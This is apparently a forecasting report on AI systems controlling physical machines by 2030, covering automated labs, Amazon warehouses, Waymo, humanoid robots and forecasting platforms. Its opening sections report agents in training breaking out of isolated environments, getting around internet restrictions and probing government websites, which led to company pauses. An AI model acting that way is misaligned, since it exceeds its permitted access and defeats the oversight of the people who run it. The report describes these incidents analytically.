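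The incident is a warning to businesses about permissions. If a shop's agents can message each other freely, they may issue a refund through a chain of requests that no employee approved. The ensembles in the forecast could be easier to control than an open group of agents because their parts need only a few fixed connections. In the returned-lamp case, the vision model has to send its inspection result to the orchestrator but does not need to contact the payment program.

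### The pauses that followed

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered what its agents had done and shut down the service that ran isolated environments for training. Some work soon resumed under tighter security, but reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks, Help Net Security reports. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until 28 August. In August, the company also restricted internal work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's possible cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models, also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

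OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September despite these measures. That week, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules, Fortune reported.

OpenAI's second pause covered more of its work. On 20 September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised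 limits in internal tests.

It is unclear whether the September pause is fully over in December 2026. Heavy use of agents continued. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* mentions a GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version than the one OpenAI shelved, so work on new models had continued or resumed in some form by November. Neither fact establishes that OpenAI lifted every restriction, because researchers may have used older models and much of the new version's training may have happened before the pause.

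The direct delay looks small, since even two lost months would be about 4% of the period from December 2026 to the end of 2030. After its work at Anthropic, METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion.

The incidents could cause a longer delay by making companies slower to let agents act without approval. OpenAI has already moved staff in response. The time its researchers spend on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, and rose faster after the Hugging Face incident. That work may eventually make agents easier to trust with refunds or machinery. Until it does, a shop might reasonably have a clerk approve its agents' actions even after the agents have become accurate enough to work alone.

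## Systems in use in warehouses, vehicles, laboratories and factories

Mistakes do more damage when software controls machines, but some companies already let software run them without a person approving each action. Automated laboratories are the clearest example of a single system that goes from computation to physical action and back.

### GPT-5 in a protein laboratory

Cell-free protein synthesis is a way to make proteins without growing living cells. It uses a mixture of lysate (the contents of broken-up bacteria), DNA that encodes the protein, and chemicals such as salts, sugars and amino acids. The ingredients affect each other, so a good mixture is hard to find by reasoning alone. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to look for a cheaper one.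 The system repeated a loop with four steps:

1. GPT-5 designs an experiment for a plate with 384 small wells. Each plate tests 78 mixtures four times each and includes controls.
2. An ordinary program checks the design against the laboratory's rules, such as which ingredients are available and how much liquid a well may hold. It rejects designs that the equipment could not carry out.
3. Other programs turn the design into instructions for the machines. Robotic arms and a track move the plate between instruments that dispense the liquids, keep the mixtures warm (usually for 20 hours) and measure how brightly they glow. The test protein is fluorescent, so a brighter well contains more of it.
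4. The measurements go back to GPT-5, which analyses them, writes notebook entries about possible explanations and designs the next plates.

Over six months, the system completed six rounds, using 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives larger totals of 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures. Smith and colleagues also give these totals for the whole project. The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 of the best published method. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre.

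The 40% saving probably overstates GPT-5's contribution. Lysate and DNA account for over 90% of the published method's cost. By the paper's figures, the new mixture costs about $390 less per litre, and about $330 of that comes from using less lysate and DNA. Smith and colleagues used standard amounts of both unless they noted otherwise, so people rather than GPT-5 probably chose those amounts. With the published method's amounts of lysate and DNA and the same yield, a gram would have cost about $530, 24% less than with the published method.

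People also helped raise the yield. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff switched to a different DNA design and improved how they prepared the lysate. At about the same time, GPT-5 gained internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the $698 method. Results then improved sharply, but any of these changes could be the reason. Better evidence of GPT-5's own ability comes from before it received that paper, when it proposed several ingredients that had made the published method cheap.

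Smith and colleagues took the $698 figure from published data instead of running the old mixture alongside the new one. The $422 figure comes from tests in small tubes that people filled by hand. In the robots' plates, the same mixture yielded 0.29 grams per litre, only slightly more than the estimated 0.25 for the old mixture. Another of GPT-5's mixtures reached 0.72 in the plates, though results varied widely between repeats.

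Laboratory staff still prepared and loaded the ingredients, wrote all the robots' protocols, adjusted liquids that the machines dispensed inaccurately, and bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. But nobody had to design the plates, and Smith and colleagues found serious mistakes in only 2 of the 480. One overfilled its wells, and a mistake in converting units left the other with only glucose and ribose, which cannot make protein. These errors remained after automatic checks had filtered the designs. The team had requested twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail those checks.

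OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one kind of cell-free system. Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on 12 other proteins, and six reached levels that a standard laboratory test could detect.

The system crosses between software and the physical world many times without a person carrying the information, which matches one of the forecast's five claims. But it is a poor example of an ensemble, because GPT-5 did the design and analysis while the robots followed scripts. Another language model ranked the designs in the first three rounds, with no clear benefit. One general model with tools was enough, which is consistent with the rival view.

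The robots can follow scripts because every plate has the same shape and starts in a known place. Returned lamps vary too much for scripts, so a robot that handles them needs a motor model or a grasp planner.

### Other automated laboratories

AutoDNA, a newer laboratory system, needs less help from people, according to its developers. Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) reports on their paper in *Nature*, by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. A team of AI agents plans and runs DNA experiments from a single typed request. Robotic arms carry samples between instruments, and the system can operate more than 20 types of equipment. People restock the ingredients and service the machines.

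AutoDNA matched experts' yields in one method of making DNA. It also stored a digital file in DNA and recovered it exactly. These results were peer reviewed, so they are stronger evidence than a company's announcement. AutoDNA's agents also configure the instruments, a job people usually do. But the agents may all be copies of one language model, so AutoDNA is not necessarily an ensemble.

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden divided the work of proposing experiments between a logic program and a language model. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, the logic program first searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns and expressed them as rules that a person can inspect. Combining these rules with chemical measurements produced 1,933 hypotheses. The language model then designed experiments and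 wrote instructions for the robots.

The Chalmers design limits the harm from a language model's unsupported claims because its hypotheses start from recorded facts. However, its most important specialist component is a logic program, whereas the forecast is about separately trained models. People set the limits of the research and still did some of the physical work.

Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes laboratory robots that run experiments around the clock while students deal with problems remotely. Automated laboratories can break down at any hour, so they can still depend on people when nobody is in the room.

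### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon has announced that it deployed its millionth robot, according to Field Technologies Online's *Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet* (2025). That total does not show how many robots are still working or how capable each one is. Many are drive units, low vehicles that carry goods across the warehouse floor. According to The Robot Report, one type, Titan, can carry up to 2,500 pounds, and another, Pegasus, has a small conveyor for packages.

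Amazon uses at least three AI systems with different functions in its warehouses:

| System | Function | Effect on machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFleet | Coordinates the movement of thousands of drive units | Directs them |
| Vulcan | Picks up and places items, using cameras and force sensors | Controls its own arm |
| Project Eluna | Looks for bottlenecks in data from conveyors and robots | None directly; it advises managers |

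Amazon compares DeepFleet to a traffic management system for a busy city and says it improves the robots' travel time by 10%. Amazon first announced that figure as a prediction in June 2025, and AWS, its cloud-computing business, still gives the same number. The figure remains a company claim, and the percentage effect on an order's total time would be smaller, because an order also spends time on shelves, at packing stations and in vans.

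Brooks argues that dexterity needs touch. Amazon calls Vulcan its first robot with a sense of touch and uses it to handle items of many shapes and sizes. Developers evidently find touch useful for some work, although π0.7 can fold shirts without it.

A company might limit an AI system to giving advice, as with Project Eluna, because a bad suggestion does less harm when a manager makes the decision. *Real-world grounding in agentic AI*, an essay by a researcher who works with Amazon's fulfilment team, warns that an agent could ignore the weight and momentum of a robot's load when suggesting its path. The essay proposes that agents halt or ask for help when they are uncertain, and that separate programs check every action against physical limits. Success at advising managers is evidence only of competence in software, even when the advice is about robots.

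Vulcan and the drive units form an ensemble of sorts. Drive units bring shelves to a Vulcan arm, which places or picks the items, so two separately trained models can contribute to one customer's order. Amazon does not present either model as an orchestrator, so ordinary warehouse software probably coordinates them, which the forecast's definition allows. Amazon therefore already comes close to meeting the weak version of the forecast, but it uses the system itself instead of selling it to customers.

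It has not replaced people on a similar scale. Tom's Hardware reported in mid-2025 that most of Amazon's 1.56 million employees worked in its warehouses.

### How Waymo's cars drive

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates driverless taxis. In December 2025, the company described its software as having a fast part and a slower part. The fast part combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The slower part, a vision-language model based on Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning car ahead. Both send their output to a third part that predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path. A separate layer checks that path.

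Waymo's division into fast and slow parts resembles the one in robot models such as GR00T. Both parts pass internal states to a shared planner, and Waymo can train them together, so the system is closer to one model with several parts than to an ensemble. A taxi ride also involves software, because the passenger books and pays through an app, but ordinary programs can handle that.

When a Waymo car's software cannot determine what to do, it can send a remote assistant a question, such as whether a lane is open. The software uses the answer as advice, and the assistant does not normally steer the car. In February 2026 the company told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time, for roughly 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once.

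### Waymo's scale

Regulatory filings give the best count of Waymo's fleet, since a recall has to state how many vehicles it covers. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November. The forecasting site FutureSearch puts the fleet at 3,871 in June, so it grew by 16% in about five months.

Waymo's usage figures come from the company. Its *2025 year in review* (2025) reported over 14 million trips and 3.8 million hours with passengers, or about 16 minutes per trip. Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February. The company announced 500,000 in March, and in November a spokesperson still said only "over half a million". Use has probably grown since March, because FutureSearch reports that driverless miles rose by about half between the second quarter and late November, to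 6 million a week.

Waymo's plans are much more ambitious. InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There* gives targets of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. To reach the first target, Waymo would have to add about 3,500 cars in the six weeks after the November recall, but it added only 617 in the five months before. FutureSearch also considers Waymo's goal of a million rides a week by the end of the year highly improbable. Forecasts for 2030 that start from company targets should be lowered similarly.

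Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* lists remote operators among the things that expansion requires. At February's ratio of assistants to cars, 20,000 cars would need about 470 assistants on duty. That is a small workforce for such a fleet, so remote assistance need not prevent growth if the cars require help no more often than now.

Tesla is growing faster from a smaller base. KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that the number of Tesla autonomous vehicles registered in Texas rose from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November. Registrations do not show how many cars carry passengers each day. Tesla claims on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries, but federal regulators opened an investigation into its Cybercab one day after the car launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California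 DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

### Waymo's safety record

In a peer-reviewed comparison published in 2025, Waymo's own researchers found that the company's driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries over 56.7 million miles than expected from human drivers in the same areas. The comparison covers ordinary streets, not freeways.

Federal crash reports provide some independent evidence on the safety of Waymo's taxis. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) found that crashes involving the taxis in the county tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. About 80% of those reported in 2026 caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious one. These reports include crashes that other drivers caused. According to Waymo, the crash rate per mile has fallen each year since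 2023.

Waymo's cars have a low crash rate but still make serious mistakes of judgement. In May 2026, floodwater washed a Waymo car off a road in San Antonio, and the company recalled its fleet. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that regulators are also examining nearly 3,000 of the cars because some passed stopped school buses. Most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. Other investigations concern a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in January.

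The dispute over freeways has restricted Waymo's service the most. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, Waymo's recall filing lists 11 times its cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* cover the earlier events in the table.

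| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Waymo begins freeway service in California |
| May 2026 | Waymo pauses freeway rides after cars enter construction zones |
| June | It recalls nearly 3,900 cars |
| July | Freeway rides resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars enter closed lanes; Waymo then restricts where its cars may drive |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter a closed construction area |
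| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | Waymo confirms that it has halted driverless freeway rides throughout the US |
| 19 November | It recalls all 4,488 cars |

None of the 11 cases caused a collision or an injury, and they were rare, at about one per 3 million miles the fleet drove on all roads in that period. But the California Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard" because workers were in the construction zones. According to KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

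The effect on Waymo's business is limited so far. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas. The cars still use ordinary streets, but some trips will take longer. The episode matters more as evidence that regulators can withdraw permission for part of a service because of a repeated mistake, even when average safety is good. All the cars run similar software, so one fault can affect thousands of vehicles at once, and a good update can correct them all.

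The second November recall concerned memory. In May, a Waymo car stopped at a junction for a police officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors, and the system did not retain the officer's signal. Once the vehicles had gone, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. The list of objects in Wang and colleagues' harness, Thea, guards against the same mistake.

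### What a taxi can show about general systems

Waymo is the strongest evidence that AI can act in the physical world reliably enough for customers to pay for it. Its expansion from 11 cities in April to 15 by late October also shows some generalisation, because streets, weather and drivers differ from city to city.

Driving a taxi is still a much narrower task than the forecast's strong version requires. A driverless taxi has to choose a path and speed and avoid contact, while a robot at a returns desk has to handle objects. Waymo can also decline trips outside its service area, but a household robot cannot easily refuse to work in an untidy kitchen.

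The time it took to develop driverless cars is another reason for caution. Google started its self-driving car project, which became Waymo, in 2009, and Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. Newer methods may speed up the development of other machines, but it would have to be much faster for them to go from trials in 2026 to wide use in 2030.

### Humanoid robots at work

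Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 of them worldwide in 2025. Many buyers wanted robots for research, teaching or entertainment, so shipments are a poor measure of how many robots do paid work. The reports below come from the companies themselves.

| Robot | Work | Reported use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Figure 02 | Loads metal parts for welding at a BMW factory | About 1,250 hours and more than 90,000 parts, by November 2025 |
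| Agility's Digit | Moves plastic crates in a warehouse in Georgia | More than 100,000 crates by November 2025 |
| Unitree's humanoids | Mixed, including research and education | More than 5,500 shipped in 2025 |
| 1X's NEO | Housework | On sale from October 2025 for $20,000 |
| Tesla's Optimus | Trials in Tesla's factories | No material amount of factory work by January 2026 |

Figure's 1,250 hours are less than one factory worker's full-time year. Waymo's cars carried passengers for about 3,000 times as long in 2025 alone. Digit averaged roughly 200 crates a day over its first 17 months of commercial work, which one person could move in a few hours. In February 2026, Toyota's Canadian manufacturing business agreed to use Digit after a year-long trial.

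The BMW trial was also too short to show how long such robots last. A robot working two eight-hour shifts on weekdays would reach the trial's 1,250 hours in about four months, but factories expect equipment to last for years. Figure identified the forearm as the main source of hardware failures but did not give an average time between failures.

Digit's work does involve coordination. It moves crates from another company's wheeled robots to a conveyor, while Agility's software, Arc, connects it with the warehouse's other systems. As with Amazon's robots, an ordinary program can handle this coordination because the steps always follow the same order.

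Housework is harder to plan in advance. When 1X put NEO on sale, it said its staff could control the robot remotely, with the owner's permission, for chores NEO had not learned. This gives the owner a useful robot sooner and 1X recordings for training. But a person who steers a robot throughout a task is doing the work, whereas Waymo's assistants only answer questions. Counting both as autonomous systems with human help would greatly exaggerate how much of the work NEO can do on its own.

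The amount of human help a humanoid robot needs affects its hourly cost more than its purchase price does. A $20,000 robot that works 2,000 hours a year for three years costs about $3.30 an hour, before maintenance and electricity. If a remote operator earns $20 an hour and controls one robot, the total exceeds $23 an hour. If the operator can supervise 40 robots, the wage adds only 50 cents an hour per robot. Cheap hardware will not make humanoids economical unless they can do most of their work without help.

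### Rules for machines near people

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. Manufacturers can often certify ordinary machines themselves, but if a safety function depends on machine learning that can change its own behaviour, an independent body must assess it. Safety functions protect people, for example by stopping a robot arm when someone comes close.

This gives manufacturers a reason to keep safety functions out of the learned model. A vision-language-action model could choose how to pick up the lamp while a conventional program limits the arm's speed and force. Wang and colleagues' harness and Liu and colleagues' robot teams divided the work in the same way, which works with one model or several.

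The regulation may also make it harder to replace one model in an ensemble. A change that the manufacturer did not plan for, including a software change, can require a new safety assessment if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities, so a buyer might wait for the manufacturer's update even if a competitor sells a better model.

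The usual emergency stop cuts power to a robot's motors, which makes a fixed arm safe but can make a two-legged robot fall on the person who pressed the button. The International Organization for Standardization has been developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. Without an agreed way to show that such a robot is safe beside people, the simplest solution is to keep people out of its reach, which is why Digit has worked in a separated area. Warehouses usually have space for this, but a household robot has to share rooms with people.

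## Forecasts by expert panels, forecasting platforms and critics

Few published forecasts about 2030 cover how many models an AI system will use. Most are about general AI, robot skills, driverless taxis or robot sales, and nearly all could come true with either ensembles or one general model.

The forecast closest to this question comes from the roboticist Giuseppe Loianno. In NYU Tandon's *It's the year 2030. What will artificial intelligence look like?*, he predicts that robots will make high-level decisions with little human input while collaborating and learning from each other. This is one person's opinion and has no probability attached, and the robots could all run the same model. IBM's roadmap also gives dates, but they are company goals.

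### General AI with and without a robot

Metaculus is a website that combines the forecasts of volunteers. In July 2026, its median date for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, and its median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. A system can pass every test in the first question using only software, but to meet the second it must also direct a robot to assemble a model car. The four-year gap suggests forecasters expect physical skill to arrive later.

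The four-year gap is only a rough sign, because the questions differ in other ways. The general system must also pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask questions meant to expose the machine, and this may account for some of the gap. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, uses the same criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Its users' expected date is in 2036, about four years after the Metaculus median. Part of that difference arises because Manifold's figure is a mean, which a few very late guesses can make much later. Still, the choice of platform can affect the forecast as much as the robot test does.

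Both Metaculus medians have moved later since the winter of 2024–25. In December 2024, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 2026. In February 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2026 to April 2038. A copy kept by Longterm Wiki shows that this second median had moved to April 2033 by February 2026. The gap between the two medians has changed much less, from about three and a half years to four.

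The criteria also require "a single unified software system". An ensemble sold as one product might qualify, but someone would have to decide whether it was unified enough. A single general model would clearly meet this requirement, so the question slightly favours the rival view.

### Questions about robot skills

In April 2026, Epoch AI and Metaculus released a series of questions about robots. *Questions by exmateriae*, a list by a Metaculus member, gives mid-October estimates for several of them. The table combines these with an estimate from Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* and an older one on household robots from Metaculus (2024).

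| Event | Date of estimate | Forecasters | Median date or chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robots on sale can build IKEA furniture on their own | October 2026 | 32 | November 2029 |
| Robots on sale can build a personal computer on their own | October 2026 | 23 | February 2030 |
| General-purpose robots can build a small house on their own | October 2026 | 16 | August 2032 |
| A robot that learns tasks from video sells for under $20,000 before 2030 | July 2026 | 112 | 74% |
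| Someone develops a reliable, general household robot | October 2025 | 53 | August 2032 |

The furniture and computer questions are the most relevant to the forecast's claim about physical competence. Their medians fall close to the start of 2030, so forecasters see a roughly even chance that such robots will be on sale by then. Building a bookcase requires more dexterity than putting a returned lamp in a bin. But the questions have only 23 and 32 forecasters, so a few new ones could move either median by months. A robot that can build a bookcase may also still be too slow or expensive for wide use.

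The $20,000 question is less demanding than it sounds. 1X already sells its NEO robot for exactly $20,000, so the price condition is almost met, and the question's title includes no requirement for how reliably the robot must work. The estimate rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. Metaculus lists Physical Intelligence's April release as one reason for a higher estimate, and the continued need for people to control robots remotely during complex tasks as one reason for a lower one.

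Forecasters disagree widely about household robots. The middle half of the Metaculus forecast runs from April 2029 to June 2038, which implies a somewhat more than 25% chance before 2030. A similar Manifold question, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, stood at 52% in July 2025. It requires only that someone develop and credibly document such a robot, so it could resolve "yes" even if households cannot buy one. Metaculus forecasters do not expect a robot that can change a baby's diaper until 2041.

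Some estimates may repeat companies' own projections. The October forecast from 12 forecasters for the largest number of drone deliveries in any year before 2031 was 500 million. One reason given on the forecast's page is that Amazon alone expects 500 million a year by the end of the decade. If the forecasters took their number from Amazon, their estimate adds no independent evidence.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

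The Forecasting Research Institute surveys more than 330 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy. It also surveys members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In April and May 2026, it asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for a demanding milestone: an AI system that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. If it does, they expect it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

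The years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so the overall chances are lower. Multiplying by 80% gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039, although combining medians like this is only approximate. These figures are weak evidence about robots, since a system could qualify as AGI without being able to handle physical objects. They also don't rule out the weak version of the forecast, which doesn't require such a broad range of abilities.

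In the same survey, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take people eight hours. Superforecasters expected this in 2028 and the public in 2037.

The panel's question about driverless taxis is a better test of physical competence. In mid-2025, the institute asked what percentage of US ride-hailing trips would be driverless in 2027 and 2030. The baseline was 0.27%, the share in the last quarter of 2024.

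| Forecaster | 2027 | 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median expert | 7.3% | 20% |
| Dan Mayland, a superforecaster | 2.2% | 17.3% |

The experts' 2030 figure comes from Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who also gives the public's median as 12%. Mayland explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He started from the share's recent trend of roughly doubling each year. Doubling 0.27% three times gives 2.2%, and doubling it six times gives 17.3%. His 2027 forecast was lower than the experts' because he expected regulation and city-by-city expansion to slow the technology's spread even if the cars were ready.

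Waymo's growth since then has been close to Mayland's path, with weekly rides in late 2026 nearly double the 2025 average. If driverless cars' share of trips has also doubled, to about 1%, the experts' forecast of 7.3% for 2027 looks too high. Even if Waymo reached its target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, about 4.5 times its November fleet, its share would be roughly 5%. The forecasts for 2030 are much closer together, and they describe wide use of one physical skill, driving, in one country.

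The panel also considered three broad scenarios for the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* quotes the slowest one, in which household robots in some modern homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. The robots are slower than most people and need consistent surroundings and occasional human guidance. The critic objects that this is already very ambitious for a slow scenario. Panellists who expected no such robots had no scenario that matched their view, so a vote for the slowest one is weak evidence that a panellist expects robots to load dishwashers.

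The percentages from this question are also easy to misread. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* points out that the survey asked what share of panellists would eventually choose each scenario, not how likely each scenario was. A respondent who answered 30% for the slow scenario might have been certain that 30% of the panel would choose it. The 23% that experts assigned to rapid progress may therefore not mean that they saw a 23% chance of it.

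Medians also don't show how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Whether AI research could speed up robots

The AI Futures Project, a research group, expects much faster progress. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems that take over coding and then AI research, so that each generation helps build the next one sooner. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the group estimates that AI is progressing 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario placed two years after its publication would happen 27 to 34 months after it.

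Its forecasts are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out delays such as OpenAI's pauses or California's freeway ban. Both kinds of delay would affect a system that controls machines.

Faster AI research could help robots because automated researchers could improve simulators, find training methods that need less data, and write the software that connects models to machines. Claude Opus 4.7's work on the robot dog is a small example of writing such software. But recordings from real robots would still be slow to collect, and somebody would still have to build the robots.

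In the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how long it would take to build the robots. They put 2025 production at about 16,000 humanoids. Their estimates for a rapid expansion assume that humanoids or similar robots become able to do most manual work and that demand for them soars at the end of 2027.

One main limit is factories, which take at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, so manufacturers would spend much of 2028 adding capacity. The other is high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six. Even if all of them went into humanoids, they would supply only 500,000 robots a year.

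Denain and Rivière nonetheless consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 in this scenario, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. They assume that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion. Robots that help build other robots could speed it up, though mainly after the first few waves of production.

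This limits what an early breakthrough could achieve. If robots become capable enough in 2027, factories could plausibly supply several industries by the end of 2030, as the middle version of the forecast requires, but if the breakthrough comes in 2029, most of the new factories will open too late. Systems built from robot arms, drones or wheeled machines are less limited because companies already make these in large numbers.

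### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks, who doubts that robots can become dexterous without touch, has kept a public record of his predictions since 2018. In most of them, he names a date before which something will not happen. The table shows those most relevant to the forecast, with his comments from *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

| Event | Not before | Brooks's view in mid-2026 |
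| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo can't expand that much in 2027 |
| Robots in use that carry a package from a vehicle into a house | 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Still open |
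| An expensive robot that can get around almost any US home | 2030 | No laboratory demonstration |

Brooks concludes that his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. His method makes a good score easier to get, because a "not before" prediction can fail only if something happens early. He has done worse on predictions that something will happen by a certain date, which are riskier. He expected some major city to reserve an area for driverless cars by 2031, and now thinks that prediction is in grave danger of being wrong.

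Brooks was too pessimistic about at least one important development. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would take people between arbitrary points before 2032, even within a restricted area. On an ordinary reading, Waymo already does this. Brooks objects that Waymo's cars rely on remote staff and on gig workers for tasks such as closing doors that passengers left open. He is right that people remain part of the service, but the weak version of the forecast allows for people who handle exceptions.

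Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, also predicts that through 2035 robots in use will have far less dexterity than human hands, and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to work close to people unless someone invents new mechanical systems. These limits would rule out much of the strong version of the forecast but leave room for wheeled robots and fixed arms. Brooks has a commercial interest because he co-founded Robust AI, which sells wheeled robots for warehouses.

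Brooks argues more generally that people confuse the speed of research with the speed of deployment. He considers making something work at scale orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. His example of very fast deployment is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total number of launches grew 38% a year for eight years. At that rate, humanoid robot production would rise from 16,000 in 2025 to about 80,000 in 2030. If production instead kept doubling every six months, as Denain and Rivière estimate it has recently, it would pass 16 million in 2030. They consider the recent rate anomalous, partly because the growth started from so few robots.

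### Slower institutional forecasts

GESDA forecasts the development of embodied AI over 5, 10 and 25 years. It expects such systems to stay mainly in simulation for the first five years and to achieve human-like manipulation only at the 25-year mark. The near-term forecast is already out of date, since physical robots now fold laundry with the help of a world model and driverless taxis carry paying passengers.

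GESDA's *Robotic software* is more optimistic and directly addresses the rival view. It predicts that in its first period, mobile robots will become almost entirely AI-powered and the problem of moving through varied surroundings will be solved. In its second, single networks that handle perception, planning and control will replace modular systems in the vast majority of applications. If these periods match those of the embodied AI outlook, modular systems would still be common in 2030 and would lose their lead in the following years. That would make the forecast more likely to come true by 2030, even if the rival view proved right in the long run.

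Other institutions expect driverless cars to spread slowly. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) forecasts large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, mostly in China and the United States. It expects only about 4% of new personal cars sold by that year to be able to drive themselves without supervision. Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026) finds that progress in robotics is similarly uneven, with companies already using robots commercially for navigation but not for most industrial and household tasks.

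According to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), the speed of progress depends on good training data and on integrating foundation models with simulation and an understanding of the physical world. Developers could achieve this integration with an ensemble of models or by training a single model.

### Sales forecasts for humanoids

Many forecasts of sales of humanoid robots come from banks, market research firms and sellers, which can benefit from interest in the industry. Their estimates for the same year can differ by a factor of six or more.

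| Source of estimate | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| UBS | Demand for 30,000 humanoids in 2026 |
| MarketsandMarkets | A market of $13.8 billion by 2028 |
| Robot vendor Robozaps | $13.25 billion in 2029 and $251 billion by 2035 |
| Goldman Sachs | $38 billion by 2035, raised from $6 billion |

*UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors* (2026) reports the UBS figure, Robozaps' *Future of Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports the MarketsandMarkets figure, and Robots in Life's *Market Intelligence* reports the Goldman Sachs figure. The UBS figure is fairly conservative. If production had continued to double every six months, it would reach about 64,000 robots in 2026, more than twice what UBS forecasts.

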